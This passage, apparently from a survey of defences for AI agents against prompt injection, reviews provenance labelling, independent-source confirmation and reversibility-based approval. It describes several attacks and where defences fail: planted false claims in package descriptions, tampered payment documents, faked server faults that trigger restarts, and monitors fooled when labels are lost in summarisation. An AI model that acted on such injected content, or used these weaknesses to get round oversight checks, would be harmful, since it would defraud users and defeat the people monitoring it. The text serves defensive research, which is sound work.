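Only four of the 195 attacks on the Gemma agent got past PIPES. The small rise in utility is probably noise, since most of it comes from one extra success in each of two sets of 20 tasks. The attacker was also Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized model that nobody had trained to attack agents, unlike the attackers that beat the defended Go programs, which were trained for that purpose.

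PIPES depends on accurate labels for who controls each field and what belongs in it. Most tools don't supply these labels, so for the structured fields Kariyappa and colleagues wrote them from documentation and up to ten sample values per field. If a label wrongly listed the restaurant's tags as platform data, the false rating could pass. They also acknowledge that PIPES doesn't check whether statements are true. A false statement gets through if it suits its field, comes from the expected source and doesn't contradict more trusted information. In a server log, PIPES would probably flag repair advice in a username field, but not a burst of real failed requests.

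*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents that choose between software packages. In the attack, a publisher adds one false sentence to its own package description, for example that a rival package is no longer maintained. The main agent tested chose that publisher's package in all 72 test pairs. Marking every description as its publisher's own words made no difference, because the agent repeated the attribution and still relied on the claim.

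Their check compares the publisher of a statement with its subject. A publisher may describe its own package but has no authority to declare a competitor's package dead, and the registry already records who owns each package. When used to decide which descriptions to edit, the check stopped 130 of 131 previously successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. On thirteen other agents, deleting the offending sentences cut the attack's success rate from 50.7% to 10.3%. As Louck and colleagues point out, the check does nothing about sellers who lie about their own products. A shopping agent probably encounters that kind of lie more often.

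### Following a value back to its source

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but it also stopped most ordinary work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) explains how it works. One language model reads the user's request and writes a plan. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted material and returns values in a fixed format. Each value has a label recording its source and who may access it, and software checks these labels against a policy before any tool runs.

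In the refund dispute, the plan might be to find the order, read the authorised total and pay it. The buyer's evidence can't change that plan. A policy that accepts amounts only from the order record also blocks the buyer's inflated figure, which the tool policy in those tests usually let through.

The labels have to stay with information when an agent rewrites it. Suppose an agent summarises a web page and later copies a setting from the summary. A monitor that checks only the latest step identifies the summary, not the web page, as the source of the setting. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) reports that tracking every earlier source blocks attacks that such a monitor misses.

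But a value with a good label can still mislead the agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that under CaMeL, untrusted data can still determine which branch of a fixed plan runs. Suppose the maintenance agent's plan is to restart a server if more than 100 requests fail in a minute, and otherwise do nothing. An outsider can't add a step to this plan but can trigger the restart by sending enough bad requests, and the label on the count won't reveal a problem because the count is correct.

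Tasks that leave a choice to the agent cause a different problem. Louck and colleagues explain that when a user asks a coding agent to add a suitable package, the user hasn't named one, so the name must come from the catalogue. The agent can't do the task if the policy accepts names only from the user, but allowing names from the catalogue also allows any that an attacker has put there.

Looser checks let agents do more but also let more attacks through. Zhang's team tested ARGUS, which allows an action only if the user's request or apparently normal content supports it. Agents using ARGUS completed 78.9% of their ordinary tasks, but 9.8% of attacks still worked, compared with 17.0% with no defence.

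### Independent confirmation

To find out whether a value is true, an agent needs sources that the outsider doesn't control. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, work out how many. Suppose N independent sources report a value and an attacker controls at most k of them. The agent accepts a value only if at least N − k sources support it. The true value always meets this standard, because at least N − k sources are honest. A false value has at most k supporters, so it fails whenever k < N − k, which is the same as

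N > 2k

If one source may be dishonest, three are enough to recover the truth. With only two, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which source to believe, so the agent has to stop and ask a person.

Pandey's team tested this on payments. Five models each had to work out the payee, account and amount from five documents, and an attacker had tampered with one document in 54 of each model's 80 trials. When the models read all the documents together, Claude Opus 4.8 resisted every attack, but the other four, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of the attacks. The researchers then had each model read the documents separately and used ordinary software to compare the answers. No fraudulent payment went through, and the software held back fewer than 4% of the honest ones. In a related test, a simplified version of CaMeL's approach made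 no payments at all, because every decisive value came from an outside source.

Independent sources are often hard to find. Pandey and colleagues found that none of the 450 software packages they examined had three independent confirmations of where its code came from. Sixteen percent appeared to, but two of the three confirmations came from GitHub, and an attacker who broke into the package's GitHub repository could forge both. Of 70,966 people, companies and other entities under sanctions, about three quarters appeared on only one authority's list. For details with a single source, such as a supplier's bank account, the method relies on a list the operator has already verified.

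Outsiders can also influence server telemetry. One failed request can leave a log entry, raise a metric and appear in a trace, so all three records depend on whoever sent it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends checking that the three agree, but warns that correlated sensors can agree and still be wrong.

Comparing different kinds of records helps more when an attacker forges only one of them. *HunterAgent* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs break-ins from several kinds of records. Forged network records reduced its precision by 8.7 percentage points, and cross-checking reduced the damage. An outsider who causes real errors leaves no mismatch between records, so the maintenance agent would still need a second cue that outside traffic can't affect.

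### Actions that somebody can undo

An agent that can't confirm a fault in time can choose a repair that will do less lasting harm if the fault is fake. *GoEX* (2024) proposed that users should be able to undo a language model's actions wherever possible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a complete undo: someone has a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user already has the authority to restore it, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the change. For example, an agent can delete a sent email from its own records, but the recipient may already have read it.

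Later changes make an action harder to undo. In tests with text files, restoring a saved copy also erased work that a colleague had done since. A more selective method kept the colleague's edits when they were in a different paragraph, but left overlapping edits for a person to sort out.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when a rule based on reversibility would have asked for approval. Their rule would have paused all 29 of the successful attacks that they could link to a particular action. A simpler rule that paused the agent before it changed anything would have caught 18. Their rule caught the other 11 only because it treated web browsing as a possible leak. It would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per ordinary run. Nobody approved or refused actions in the replay, so it doesn't show whether a busy engineer would have refused the harmful ones.

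People may also disagree about what counts as reversible. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools with AI help, the ratings matched the draft classification for only 75 and were stricter for 67.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) uses a formula to decide which repairs an agent may carry out by itself:

score = 1 − (B ÷ B_max) × (1 − r)

B measures how much of the system the repair could disrupt, and B_max is the highest B among the repairs being considered. r measures how easily someone could undo the repair, on a scale from 0 to 1. By default, repairs that score at least 0.6 run automatically and the rest go to a person. A restart has an r of 0.1. If it could disrupt half as much as the most disruptive option, it scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so a person decides.

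Going back to an earlier configuration has an r of 0.9, so it scores at least 0.9 and always runs automatically. But the earlier configuration may be less secure, and an attacker who faked the fault could break in before anyone restored the newer configuration. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes blocking irreversible repairs unless an operator authorises them, but it too warns that a reversible action can do harm before it is reversed.

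Some repair agents undo their own mistakes. STRATUS saves the state of the system before each repair and reverses the repair if a measure of severity gets worse, according to *POLAR* (2026). Chen et al. (2025) report in *STRATUS* that the agent succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of repair problems, but those problems involved ordinary faults. An outsider who fakes a fault may also control the measure that decides whether the repair stays. If the outsider's bad requests stop just after a needless repair, the errors disappear and the repair looks like a success.

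Undoing an action helps least when the outsider wants only a temporary effect. When the security agent in *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) acts alone, it may take only reversible steps, such as cutting off a user's live session, and must prepare a script to reverse each one. An outsider who wanted to interrupt that user for ten minutes has succeeded even if the script works.
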